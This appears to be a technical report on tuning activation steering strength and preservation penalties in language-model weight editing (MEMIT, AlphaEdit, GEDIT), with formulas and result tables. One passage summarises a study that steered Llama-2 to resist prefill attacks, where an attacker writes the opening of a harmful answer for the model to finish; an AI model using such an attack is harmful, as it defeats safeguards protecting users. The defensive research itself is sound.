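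Adding a constant shifts every eigenvalue by the same amount. Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf developed an estimator that has no constant to tune. It keeps the eigenvectors of the sample matrix but adjusts each eigenvalue separately, aiming for the smallest overall error when the numbers of samples and dimensions are both large.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, used this estimator for *whitening*, which rescales data so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues, so it has the same weakness as inversion. In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, they gave a classifier a reliable cue, a misleading cue and a varying number of pure noise features. With close to 1,000 noise features, whitening with the raw covariance matrix worked badly. It inflated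 noise directions that barely varied in the sample, and the classifier used them to fit the training labels. With the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, whitening worked clearly better than no whitening, even when noise features outnumbered examples.

The benefit was much smaller on real data. On two image benchmarks, the shrunken estimate gave better average results than the raw one, but the difference was not statistically significant. On a text benchmark with about 206,000 training examples, the two were nearly equivalent. Holstege and colleagues studied classifiers rather than steering, so their results can guide how to estimate a matrix but not which matrix to use as the measure of damage. The results suggest that shrinkage matters most when the number of samples is close to the number of dimensions, and is a harmless precaution otherwise.

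COAST and MISVO avoid the problem differently. They multiply by the damage matrix in small gradient steps and never invert it, so a direction whose damage is underestimated goes unpenalised but does not receive an enormous push.

Shrinkage can improve an estimate of activation variance when there is too little data, but even a perfect estimate won't predict damage well if variance is a poor guide to it, as Razdan and Balamurugan's results suggest it may be.

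Before relying on a matrix $A$, a team can test it on a dozen vectors of equal length, some random and some candidates for use. They compute $u^\top Au$ for each vector, then steer with it on unrelated prompts and measure the KL divergence and the loss on protected benchmarks. Euclidean length predicts the same damage for every vector, so the matrix is worth using only if it ranks them by measured damage clearly better than chance. Otherwise, the plain vector is the safer choice.

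## Setting the strength of a steering vector

Once the direction of a steering vector is fixed, the remaining choice is its strength, α. Raising α increases both the target behaviour and the side effects, but at different rates, so some values of α give a much better trade-off than others.

In an early study, *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-chat to resist an attack in which the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model to finish. They measured general quality with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, where GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

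| Strength | Successful attacks | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 6.53 |
| 0.25 | 88% | 6.24 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 6.05 |
| 0.75 | 74% | 4.67 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 0.5 stopped 6% of the attacks and lowered quality by half a point. Raising it further to 0.75 stopped another 12% but lowered quality by another 1.4 points. Stickland and colleagues likened a one-point loss to halving the computation used to train the model. The success rates are rough because they come from only 50 attacks.

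Their remedy, KL-then-steer, trains the model before it is used with steering. During training, it adds steering vectors of random strength while the model processes ordinary questions, and adjusts the weights until the steered model's probabilities are close to those of the original, unsteered model. The training questions include no attacks, so the vector can still change how the model responds to them. At strength 0.75, the trained model scored 5.17 instead of 4.67, and 74% of attacks succeeded in both cases. Most of the damage remained, and the user still has to choose α.

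### Steering as reweighting

In a paper for the ICML 2026 conference, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive how the target behaviour and the damage depend on α, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. They make these assumptions:

- A concept is a set of tokens, and every token belongs to exactly one concept.
- Each context contains tokens of one concept only. A given token has one probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all other contexts.
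- The model stores one vector for each context, and a single matrix converts it into token scores, with no layers in between.
- Training has succeeded perfectly, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

The steering vector is a difference of means. Because the conversion to scores is linear, adding $\alpha v$ changes the score of token $z$ by $\alpha M(z)$. Here $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that do not. Steering therefore multiplies each token's original probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results to sum to 1:

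$$p_\alpha(z)=\frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'}p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

$M$ is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Here is an invented example with four tokens and a vector for joy:

| α | "ecstatic" ($M=2$) | "happy" ($M=1$) | "the" ($M=0$) | "sad" ($M=-1$) | Both joy tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
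| 2 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

Although "happy" belongs to the target concept, its probability rises only up to about α = 2 and then falls. A token gains probability only while its $M$ is above the average $M$ of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α, so it eventually exceeds the $M$ of every token except those with the highest $M$. Tokens outside the concept always peak before tokens inside it; in the example, "the" peaks at about α = 0.45. Over some range of α, unrelated words are therefore losing probability while several words for the concept are still likely. Above that range, one or a few words take most of the probability, which fits the repetition that Braun and colleagues saw at high strengths.

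The concept as a whole behaves more simply. If $F$ is the total probability of its tokens, then

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha}=F(1-F)\,\big(\bar M_{\text{target}}-\bar M_{\text{other}}\big)$$

where the two averages are over tokens inside and outside the concept. With a constant difference between the averages, this is the equation of the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off near 1. The difference does vary with α, which stretches or squeezes the curve, but $F$ always rises.

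For damage, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the increase in cross-entropy on the training data. Near α = 0 it is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\times\text{average over contexts of }\operatorname{Var}(M)$$

The variance is over tokens, weighted by their original probabilities. Steering does harm when it favours some tokens over others in contexts that give no reason to. The Fisher penalty in the previous section also measures half the variance of the score changes, because in a perfectly trained model the increase in cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the original model. In the four-token example the variance is 0.39, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.20 at α = 1 and 0.79 at α = 2. The exact values are 0.22 and 1.00, so the approximation is a fifth too low at α = 2.

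Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily worsens overall performance. Their conclusion assumes perfect training, which removes the term proportional to α. A real model is not exactly optimal for any particular text, so a small push in one direction might lower its cross-entropy slightly.

The simplified model also wrongly predicts that cross-entropy keeps rising without limit as α grows. At large α it actually levels off, because a transformer rescales activations before each block and again before computing the token scores. Each later block can therefore add only a limited amount to the residual stream, while $\alpha v$ keeps growing. After the last rescaling, only the direction of $v$ is left, so the transformer gives the same probabilities whatever the prompt.

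### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with between 9 million and 8 billion parameters. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. For each vector they used 500 texts that show the concept and 500 that do not.

The cross-entropy prediction held best. On a million tokens of web text, every model's cross-entropy followed a U-shaped curve around zero strength and levelled off at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens also rose and fell as predicted. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens after steering towards joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Vectors built from only ten texts of each kind produced the same patterns.

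The sigmoid was less reliable, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe the predicted shape as true more often than false. For each strength, a judge model checked 384 completions for the concept. Steering at early layers gave erratic curves and often promoted words unrelated to the concept. The curves were messier for lying than for joy, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models. Sometimes the most likely token was a punctuation mark over part of the range of strengths, which produced degenerate text and a dip in the curve.

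The judge's errors caused some of the irregularities. When Gemma 3 1B was steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear early, disappear and return. The judge had counted early answers containing words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Adding examples of near misses to its instructions removed most of the false peak.

Under the standard instructions, the judge also had to accept any word linked to the concept, even in text that made no sense. Scores measured this way can keep rising with steering strength long after the answers have become useless, so they can't be used to decide when to stop increasing it.

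### Preference and utility

*Why Steering Works*, from February 2026, measures efficacy and damage without a judge. Each question comes with two suitable answers, one that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

$$\text{preference}=\log\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\log\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose a model has to describe a restaurant in one word and gives "excellent" a probability of 0.3 and "terrible" 0.4. Its preference is −0.29 and its utility 0.85. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.1, preference rises to 1.39, but utility falls to 0 because half the probability now goes to other words.

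These measures can detect changes too small to show up in sampled answers. But utility counts every answer outside the pair as a failure. If steering moved probability from "terrible" to "superb", utility would fall even though the reviews were still good.

The experiments used Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with data on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench. As α moved away from zero, preference changed linearly at first, then levelled off. Utility peaked near zero, fell on both sides and then levelled off too. Scaling changes to the weights in the same way produced similar curves.

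The paper explains both curves with the account mentioned earlier, in which ordinary activations lie near a curved surface and strong steering takes them out of this usual region. A number $D$ between 0 and 1 represents how reliably later layers process the steered activations:

$$D(\alpha)=\left(1+\frac{(\alpha-\alpha_0)^2}{w}\right)^{-p}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the strength at which the line of steering meets the surface, $w$ sets the width of the reliable range, and $p$ sets how quickly reliability falls outside it. All three can differ between positive and negative α. The formulas for the two curves are

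$$\text{preference}=(s\alpha+c)\,D(\alpha)+b,\qquad \text{utility}=c'D(\alpha)+b'$$

where the remaining letters are constants to fit. Preference has a term $s\alpha$ because the vector points towards the trait. Utility has no such term, on the assumption that the vector points neither towards nor away from good answers in general. All loss of utility therefore comes from $D$. If $\alpha_0$ is not zero, a small push can even raise utility, which happened in some of the experiments.

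Most fits had an $R^2$ above 0.95 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than a flat line at the average). However, such close fits are weak evidence for the explanation behind the formulas, because the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and the curves are smooth. The formulas also allow separate versions of $D$ for preference and utility, so the fits do not test whether one cause drives both.

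The table shows $R^2$ for difference-of-means vectors, first on the questions used to fit the curve and then, as a harder test, on held-out questions with the same curve.

| Model and data | Preference: fitted → held out | Utility: fitted → held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 → −0.14 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 → 0.75 | 0.98 → 0.97 |
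| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.99 → 0.37 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 → 0.80 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

Utility curves usually carried over, but preference curves did so less well. The psychopathy vectors raised accuracy from 50% to only 53% on Gemma and 55% on Qwen, so their curves were nearly flat and left little for a formula to predict. Some curves for weight changes did far worse, with values down to −12. A team should therefore not choose its final α from a curve fitted to the prompts it used to build the vector.

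### Two explanations of the damage

One of the two papers attributes the damage to reweighting at the output, because the vector makes certain tokens more likely even where they do not belong. Performance would suffer even if the network processed every activation perfectly. The other paper attributes the damage to activations leaving their usual region inside the network, so that later layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

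The published curves fit both accounts. Near zero, both allow damage to grow with the square of α. At large strengths, both predict a plateau, one because the model rescales its activations and the other because reliability has already fallen as far as it can. Either account could also explain why KL-then-steer helped, because the method both trains the later layers on steered activations and directly penalises changes in the output on ordinary questions.

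An experimenter could separate them by applying the reweighting without the steering. This would mean measuring how a very small α changes each token's score, multiplying that change up to the strength of interest, and adding it to the unsteered model's scores. Activations would stay in their usual region. If the result were as bad as real steering, reweighting would explain the damage. Any additional damage from real steering would come from how the later layers respond to a large push.

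Another test would compare two vectors of equal length that have the same effect on the output at small α, one along directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot and the other along directions in which they hardly vary. If steering does damage by pushing activations outside their usual region, the second vector should break the model at a lower strength.

The choice of damage matrix depends on whether side effects come mainly from reweighting or from activations leaving their usual region. COAST, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, penalises movement most in directions where activations are usually large. If leaving the region is the main problem, this is close to the opposite of what a user needs, because activations leave it fastest in directions where they are usually small. Both mechanisms probably contribute, reweighting more at small strengths and departure more at larger ones,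 but neither paper tests this.

### Training a vector to keep utility

*Why Steering Works* also proposes a way to train a vector (or a weight change) with both measures in mind. Its objective, SPLIT, uses the model's cross-entropy losses on the two answers, $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$:

$$\min\;\;\lambda_+\ell_++\lambda_-\ell_-+\gamma\,\max\big(0,\;\theta-(\ell_--\ell_+)\big)$$

The first two terms keep both answers likely, which protects utility. The difference $\ell_--\ell_+$ is the preference, and the last term pushes it up until it reaches the target $\theta$. After that, the last term is zero, and the objective only rewards making both answers more likely. The weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ play the same role as λ in this report, so raising them relative to $\gamma$ gives a gentler vector.

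For the AxBench concepts, the paper combined a judge model's scores for concept, relevance and fluency into one score from 0 to 2.

| Vector | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Best other training objective | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |

Training clearly improved on the difference of means. SPLIT's advantage over the best alternative is less certain because the test had only 80 questions. SPLIT also protects only the answers in its training pairs. A vector trained on restaurant reviews could still damage arithmetic, and neither the objective nor this score would measure that damage.

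### What each step of α buys

To see how the two curves combine, suppose the probability of the target behaviour is $\text{sigmoid}(\alpha-2)$, where $\text{sigmoid}(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, and the loss on some protected measure is $0.02\alpha^2$.

| Step in α | Gain in target probability | Added loss | Gain per unit of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 7.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 3.9 |
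| 2 to 3 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.1 |

The steps from α = 1 to α = 3 increase the behaviour most, but each step adds less of the behaviour per unit of loss than the one before. By α = 4, the behaviour is already present 88% of the time, and beyond that the loss grows faster than at any lower α.

Maximising target probability minus λ times the loss gives α = 3.6 at λ = 1 and α = 2.7 at λ = 2. Doubling λ lowers α by only a quarter, rather than halving it as in the earlier model with a linear gain, because the target curve is flattening at α = 3.6 and is steeper at lower strengths.

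If we instead limit the loss to 0.10, α can be at most 2.2, which gives a target probability of 0.56. The probability rises to 0.76 with a limit of 0.20 and to 0.92 with a limit of 0.40.

### Searching in two steps

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a search procedure from their results. It first finds the largest strength at which the model has not yet clearly broken down. It then searches below it for the strength that produces the most of the target concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit.

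Breakdown is easy to detect from next-token probabilities because a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or unrelated prompts start to produce the same predictions. A team can check for it by doubling α repeatedly and comparing the predictions on a handful of prompts, without generating or judging any text. This check also guards against mistaking a broken model for a stable one. A search that tried only large values of α could make that mistake because cross-entropy is flat on the plateau.

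Within the usable range, both the target behaviour and the loss normally rise with α, so the best value is usually the largest one that keeps the loss within the limit. Repeatedly halving the interval finds it quickly, since five tests narrow a range of 0 to 8 to a width of 0.25. Real curves can dip, so a few lower values are also worth testing. These tests may also show that using the last part of the allowed loss adds almost nothing to the target behaviour, as in the last rows of the table above.

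Steering with a small α can have an effect that sampled answers don't show. If it raises a word's probability from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, a few hundred answers will probably not contain the word. A vector that seems to do nothing may only need a larger α, and comparing the probabilities of a few target words with and without steering would show this.

The strength at which a token's probability peaks differs between prompts, so any single α is a compromise. A later section covers strengths that vary by input.

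### A ceiling from a KL budget

The maximum α can be calculated from a limit on KL divergence. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used this method to shorten the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. They built a steering vector from 50 pairs of wordy and concise solutions and added it at every generated token.

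For a small α, the token scores change by $\alpha Jv$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the scores respond to small changes at the steered layer. Let $a=\|Jv\|$ be the length of this change per unit of α. KL divergence is about half the variance of the score changes, and that variance can never exceed half their squared length. Azizi and colleagues prove that the resulting limit also holds for large changes:

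$$\mathrm{KL}\le\tfrac14\,\|\text{change in scores}\|^2\approx\tfrac14\,a^2\alpha^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \alpha_{\max}=\frac{2\sqrt\varepsilon}{a}$$

where ε is the largest KL divergence allowed. With ε = 0.001, the value they used, and $a=0.1$, the ceiling is 0.63.

The response of a real network also changes along the way. If $L$ limits how fast $J$ can change, the bound becomes $\tfrac14\left(a\alpha+\tfrac12L\alpha^2\right)^2$. Azizi and colleagues drop its smallest term, solve a cubic equation and shrink the answer by a safety factor. Setting the full bound equal to ε is simpler, because taking the square root leaves a quadratic equation:

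$$\alpha_{\max}=\frac{-a+\sqrt{a^2+4L\sqrt\varepsilon}}{L}$$

With $L=0.1$ as well, this gives 0.50, compared with 0.45 from their formula.

The calculated ceilings led to strengths of 0.275, 0.46 and 0.50 for three models. On a set of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's average solution shrank from 3,984 to 1,543 tokens, and its accuracy was almost unchanged (88.8% before, 89.0% after). In a sweep of strengths on that model, accuracy began to fall close to the calculated strength. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the choice of ε, because a limit of 0.004 would have doubled the simple ceiling.

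The calculation also does not guarantee that the divergence stays within the limit. Azizi and colleagues estimate $a$ as the median over 50 activations, so about half of all activations are more sensitive than this estimate. Where the sensitivity is twice the median, the divergence can be four times the limit. A high percentile would be safer than the median.

If the bound held at ε = 0.001, the change in the vector of token scores would have a Euclidean norm of at most 0.063, which would alter the odds between any two tokens by at most 9%. That seems unlikely to remove three fifths of a solution. The bound covers only the direct effect at one position, but steering every token also changes the earlier activations that attention uses, so the true divergence may have been well above the limit.

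Measuring the divergence avoids these problems and needs no derivatives. Suppose steering at α = 0.5 gives an average KL divergence of 0.002 on unrelated prompts. If divergence grows with the square of α, it equals $0.008\alpha^2$, and a limit of 0.05 allows α up to 2.5. The quadratic rule may no longer hold at 2.5, so the team should measure again there and lower α if the divergence is over the limit.

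## Setting the penalty in a weight edit

A user must choose λ before computing a weight edit, because λ is part of the equation that produces the edit, whereas α can be changed at any time while a steered model runs. Published defaults for λ range from 10 to 20,000. The strength of the edits can't be judged from these values alone, but a short calculation puts them on a common scale.

### The closed-form edit

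Suppose a team wants to change several facts at once. It puts the keys of the new facts into the columns of a matrix $K_1$ and the target values into $V_1$. The current weights $W$ produce $WK_1$, so the missing part is $R=V_1-WK_1$, and each column $r$ of $R$ is the *residual* of one fact. The edit $\Delta$ should supply the missing part and change the outputs for ordinary keys $k_0$ as little as possible:

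$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta K_1-R\|^2+\lambda\,\mathbb E\,\|\Delta k_0\|^2$$

The second term depends on the old keys only through their second moment $C=\mathbb E[k_0k_0^\top]$. Nobody has to list the facts to preserve, because running the model on ordinary text is enough to estimate $C$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the edit:

$$(\Delta K_1-R)K_1^\top+\lambda\Delta C=0\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Delta=RK_1^\top\left(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda C\right)^{-1}$$

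This is ridge regression of the residuals on the keys, with $C$ as the damage matrix.

### One fact

For a single key $k$ with residual $r$, everything depends on one number:

$$s=k^\top C^{-1}k$$

Multiplying out shows that $(kk^\top+\lambda C)\,C^{-1}k=(s+\lambda)\,k$. The edit is therefore $\Delta=r\,k^\top C^{-1}/(\lambda+s)$, and two results follow directly:

$$\Delta k=\frac{s}{\lambda+s}\,r,\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\,\|\Delta k_0\|^2=\frac{\|r\|^2\,s}{(\lambda+s)^2}$$

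The new fact gets a fraction $s/(\lambda+s)$ of the change it needs. The damage from the edit is the average squared change in the outputs for ordinary keys.

A key has a large $s$ if it points in directions that are rare among ordinary keys. The fact stored under that key is easy to edit because the edit changes the output for few other keys. A key that resembles many others has a small $s$, and its fact is hard to edit.

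Writing $f$ for the fraction achieved and eliminating λ gives

$$\text{damage}=\frac{\|r\|^2}{s}\,f^2$$

So λ only selects a point on this curve, and $s$ determines how high the curve is. For any fact, making 90% of the edit does 19% less damage than making all of it, and making half does 75% less. But if one fact's $s$ is a tenth of another's, editing it does ten times the damage at every fraction.

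### A batch of three facts

With several facts, the matrix $S=K_1^\top C^{-1}K_1$ replaces $s$. If its off-diagonal entries are zero, the edits do not interfere, and the single-fact formulas hold for each. Take three such facts with $s$ = 9, 1 and 0.1, and residuals of length 1. Each cell in the middle columns shows the fraction achieved, followed by the damage:

| λ | $s=9$ | $s=1$ | $s=0.1$ | Effective number of edits | Total damage |
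|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47; 0.02 | 0.09; 0.01 | 0.01; 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.90; 0.09 | 0.50; 0.25 | 0.09; 0.08 | 1.49 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.99; 0.11 | 0.91; 0.83 | 0.50; 2.50 | 2.40 | 3.44 |
| 0 | 1; 0.11 | 1; 1.00 | 1; 10.00 | 3.00 | 11.11 |

The effective number of edits is the sum of the fractions, which is also the effective degrees of freedom of the batch. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.1 raises this number by 0.91 and multiplies the damage by eight. At λ = 0.1, the hardest fact accounts for 73% of the damage, although the model has stored only half of that fact.

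Interference between similar keys can make facts that are easy to edit separately hard to edit together. Suppose two facts each have $s=1$, but their keys are similar enough that the off-diagonal entry of $S$ is 0.9. $S$ then has eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1. The batch behaves like an easy edit with $s=1.9$ if both facts need the same residual, but like a hard one with $s=0.1$ if they need opposite residuals. Completing the edits does 19 times as much damage when the residuals are opposite as when they are the same. Moving one of two similar landmarks to Paris and the other to Rome may therefore be harder than moving both to Paris.

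### Exact constraint or least squares

ROME's exact constraint corresponds to the single-fact formula at λ = 0, with damage of $\|r\|^2/s$.

MEMIT uses the least-squares version, with λ above zero. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) set λ to 15,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and to 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX. A typical $s$ is similarly large. Averaged over ordinary keys, $s$ equals the number of dimensions, because the average of $k^\top C^{-1}k$ is the trace of $C^{-1}C$. Keys in GPT-J have 16,384 dimensions, so a fact with an average $s$ would get 52% of its change at λ = 15,000.

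Half the intended change at each layer may be enough because MEMIT edits a range of layers, six in GPT-J. Before editing each layer, MEMIT measures how much of the target change is still missing and divides it equally among the layers left to edit. If every layer achieves half its share, and each contribution reaches the last edited layer intact, the whole edit achieves 77% of the target change.

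MEMIT has a second limit, which acts before λ does. While searching for the new value, it caps the length of the target change at three quarters of the length of the original activation on GPT-J, and at three tenths on GPT-NeoX. Halving a residual cuts its damage to a quarter at any λ, but it also keeps the target closer to the original activation. If the cap is too tight for a fact, the edit will fail even if it reproduces the target perfectly. A team that copies λ from another model should check this cap too.

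In 2024, *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* introduced EMMET, which imposes ROME's exact constraint on a whole batch:

$$\Delta=R\,S^{-1}K_1^\top C^{-1}$$

EMMET and MEMIT had nearly the same editing scores and degraded Llama-2-7B similarly on four language tasks, although EMMET's developers had hoped that its exact edits would do less harm to other abilities. They suggest that exactness has little value because the key is only an average over many phrasings of the fact.

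The algebra suggests another reason. Inverting $S$ is numerically unstable when some facts are hard or have similar keys, so EMMET adds 0.1 to the diagonal of $S$. The result is identical to the least-squares edit with λ = 0.1, or with λ = 0.1$w$ if a preservation weight $w$ also multiplies $C$. Without this added term, $w$ would cancel and have no effect. This would explain why, in the paper's tests of different preservation weights on three models, both methods reached the same best score but EMMET needed a larger weight.

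### Sweeps of the preservation weight

Meng and colleagues varied λ for MEMIT on GPT-J. As λ increased, specificity and fluency rose steadily while efficacy and generalization fell, and a combined score peaked at a λ of around 10,000. Yoon and colleagues ran a similar sweep in 2024 on Llama-3-8B, inserting 1,024 facts together into a single layer. All scores are percentages. An edit counts as effective if the new answer is more probable than the old one, and a neighbouring fact counts as preserved if the old answer is more probable than the new one.

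| λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92.6 | 89.8 | 53.0 |
| 1,000 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 52.9 |
| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| 500,000 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 87.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 |

They chose λ = 50,000. Above that value, the table shows the expected trade-off between efficacy and specificity. Below it, both scores were worse, and changing λ by a factor of 100 made no difference. Specificity of 53% is close to what random guessing between the two answers would score, so the edits had probably damaged the layer badly enough to interfere with the new facts as well. The single-fact formula cannot predict this because it treats the rest of the network as intact.

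Someone who tried only values from 100 to 10,000 would have concluded that λ hardly matters. A first sweep should therefore cover several powers of ten on either side of the number of key dimensions and include a value so large that most edits fail.

### AlphaEdit's projection and the penalty that remains

Least squares gives every old direction a finite price. *AlphaEdit* (2024) instead confines the edit to directions that ordinary keys do not use, with the same kind of projection as AlphaSteer. Here the projection $P$ comes from a matrix $K_0$ of ordinary keys. If $PK_0$ were exactly zero, the preservation term would vanish, leaving an ordinary ridge problem:

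$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta PK_1-R\|^2+\lambda\|\Delta P\|^2\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \Delta P=RK_1^\top P\left(K_1K_1^\top P+\lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

For one fact, the fraction achieved is again $s/(\lambda+s)$, but now $s=k^\top Pk$, the squared length of the part of the key that remains after the projection. AlphaEdit sets λ to 10. In this formula, λ controls how much of each edit is achieved, in addition to safeguarding the matrix inversion, which is the role later papers describe.

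*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that the projection's guarantee does not hold. As with AlphaSteer, no eigenvalue is exactly zero, so the method treats those below a threshold such as 0.02 as zero, and each edit slightly changes the old outputs. Over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B, the accumulated change grew and often exceeded MEMIT's. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), which merges edits from several parties, notes that the projection is also approximate because it is computed from a finite sample of keys.

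BetaEdit's remedy is to put the preservation penalty back, inside the projection:

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top P\left(\lambda_2I+(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda_1K_0K_0^\top)P\right)^{-1}$$

The penalty is still infinite for the strongest old directions, but for the others it now depends on how strongly ordinary keys project onto them. The extra penalty $\lambda_2$ stays at 10.

### GEDIT's two changes to the penalty

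Liu, Liu and colleagues introduced GEDIT in November 2026 in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*. They argue that earlier penalties do not single out the most important old knowledge and that they treat easy and hard edits alike. GEDIT changes both the damage matrix and the way λ is set.

The new damage matrix comes from a statistical model of ordinary keys, called low-rank plus diagonal:

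$$k=b+Uz+\varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the average key. The columns of $U$ span the directions in which keys vary most, $z$ is a vector of random coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ is leftover variation, which the model assumes to be independent in each coordinate. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the leftover variances, the second moment of the keys is $UU^\top+\bar D$, with $\bar D=D+bb^\top$. The average damage then splits into two parts, and each gets its own weight:

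$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta K_1-R\|^2+\beta\,\|\Delta U\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(\Delta\bar D\Delta^\top)$$

Liu and colleagues let β go to infinity, which forbids any change along $U$, the "core" subspace. If the columns of $M$ are perpendicular directions that span everything outside the core, the solution is

$$\Delta=RK_1^\top M\left(M^\top(K_1K_1^\top+\lambda\bar D)M\right)^{-1}M^\top$$

Like BetaEdit, this combines a hard cutoff with unequal prices in the directions that remain.

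To estimate the core, they ran the models on Wikipedia, collected ten million keys and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance. The core consists of the leading eigenvectors that account for a share γ of the variance, for example 85%. It is low-rank only in a relative sense, since at γ = 0.9 it has 9,104 of the 14,336 dimensions in Llama-3-8B and 9,773 of the 16,384 in GPT-J. Half the variance fits into 1,472 dimensions in Llama-3-8B and 639 in GPT-J.

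Closing off the core also saves time, because the matrix to invert is smaller. For Llama at γ = 0.9, the inversion takes about one-twentieth of the computation. GEDIT made 10,000 successive edits to Llama or GPT-J in 12 hours on one graphics card.

The second change concerns λ. Liu and colleagues define the *editability* of a fact as $s/\lambda$ and prove the single-fact formula in these terms:

$$\Delta k=\frac{\text{editability}}{1+\text{editability}}\;r$$

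For GEDIT, $s=k^\top M(M^\top\bar DM)^{-1}M^\top k$. The user chooses one editability $c$ for all facts, and the method computes a separate penalty for each:

$$\lambda=\frac{s}{c}$$

Every fact then gets the same fraction of its change, $c/(1+c)$, which is about 67% at $c=2$ and 56% at $c=1.25$. Harder facts get a smaller λ.

The same rule works for other editors, each with its own $s$, and explains why their default λ values differ so much. When Liu and colleagues applied it to AlphaEdit on Llama with $c=1.25$, it gave an average λ of about 10, which is the published default. They found that the rule also agrees with MEMIT's default of 15,000. The two defaults are therefore about equally strong, even though one is 1,500 times the other.

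In a long sequence of edits, GEDIT adds the keys of earlier edits to the damage matrix and gives old knowledge a fixed weight relative to them. The user therefore still has to set that weight, γ and $c$. Under this rule, $s$ tends to fall as earlier edits accumulate in the matrix, and λ falls with it, so the penalty weakens as the amount to protect grows.

### Tests of GEDIT

Editing a fresh copy of the model each time gives the cleanest test of a penalty, because damage cannot accumulate. Liu and colleagues did this for 10,000 facts on GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. Every method preserved nearly all correct answers about neighbouring facts, so the researchers also measured how much the probability of those answers fell.

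| Method | Efficacy: GPT2-XL / GPT-J / Llama (%) | Fall in probability of neighbouring facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.7 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 4.8 / 5.5 / 5.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.4 / 99.7 / 96.5 | 3.4 / 3.0 / 3.0 |
| GEDIT | 99.2 / 99.9 / 99.9 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.0 |

GEDIT did about a third of AlphaEdit's damage and had higher efficacy. Its near-perfect efficacy shows that an edit can succeed without achieving the full change that the search set as the target.

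Editing the same model repeatedly is harder. The next table gives results after 5,000 edits, made one at a time, on CounterFact, a standard set of false facts for testing editors. HSE is a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits, and all the other methods in the table had the same protection. An answer counted as right only if it was the model's top prediction. Even the unedited models rarely met this standard on neighbouring facts. Each cell shows efficacy, generalization and specificity, in percent.

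| Method | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | specificity 10.6 | specificity 14.3 | specificity 21.6 |
| HSE | 60.9 / 34.1 / 6.3 | 71.5 / 37.7 / 6.6 | 87.1 / 65.4 / 14.4 |
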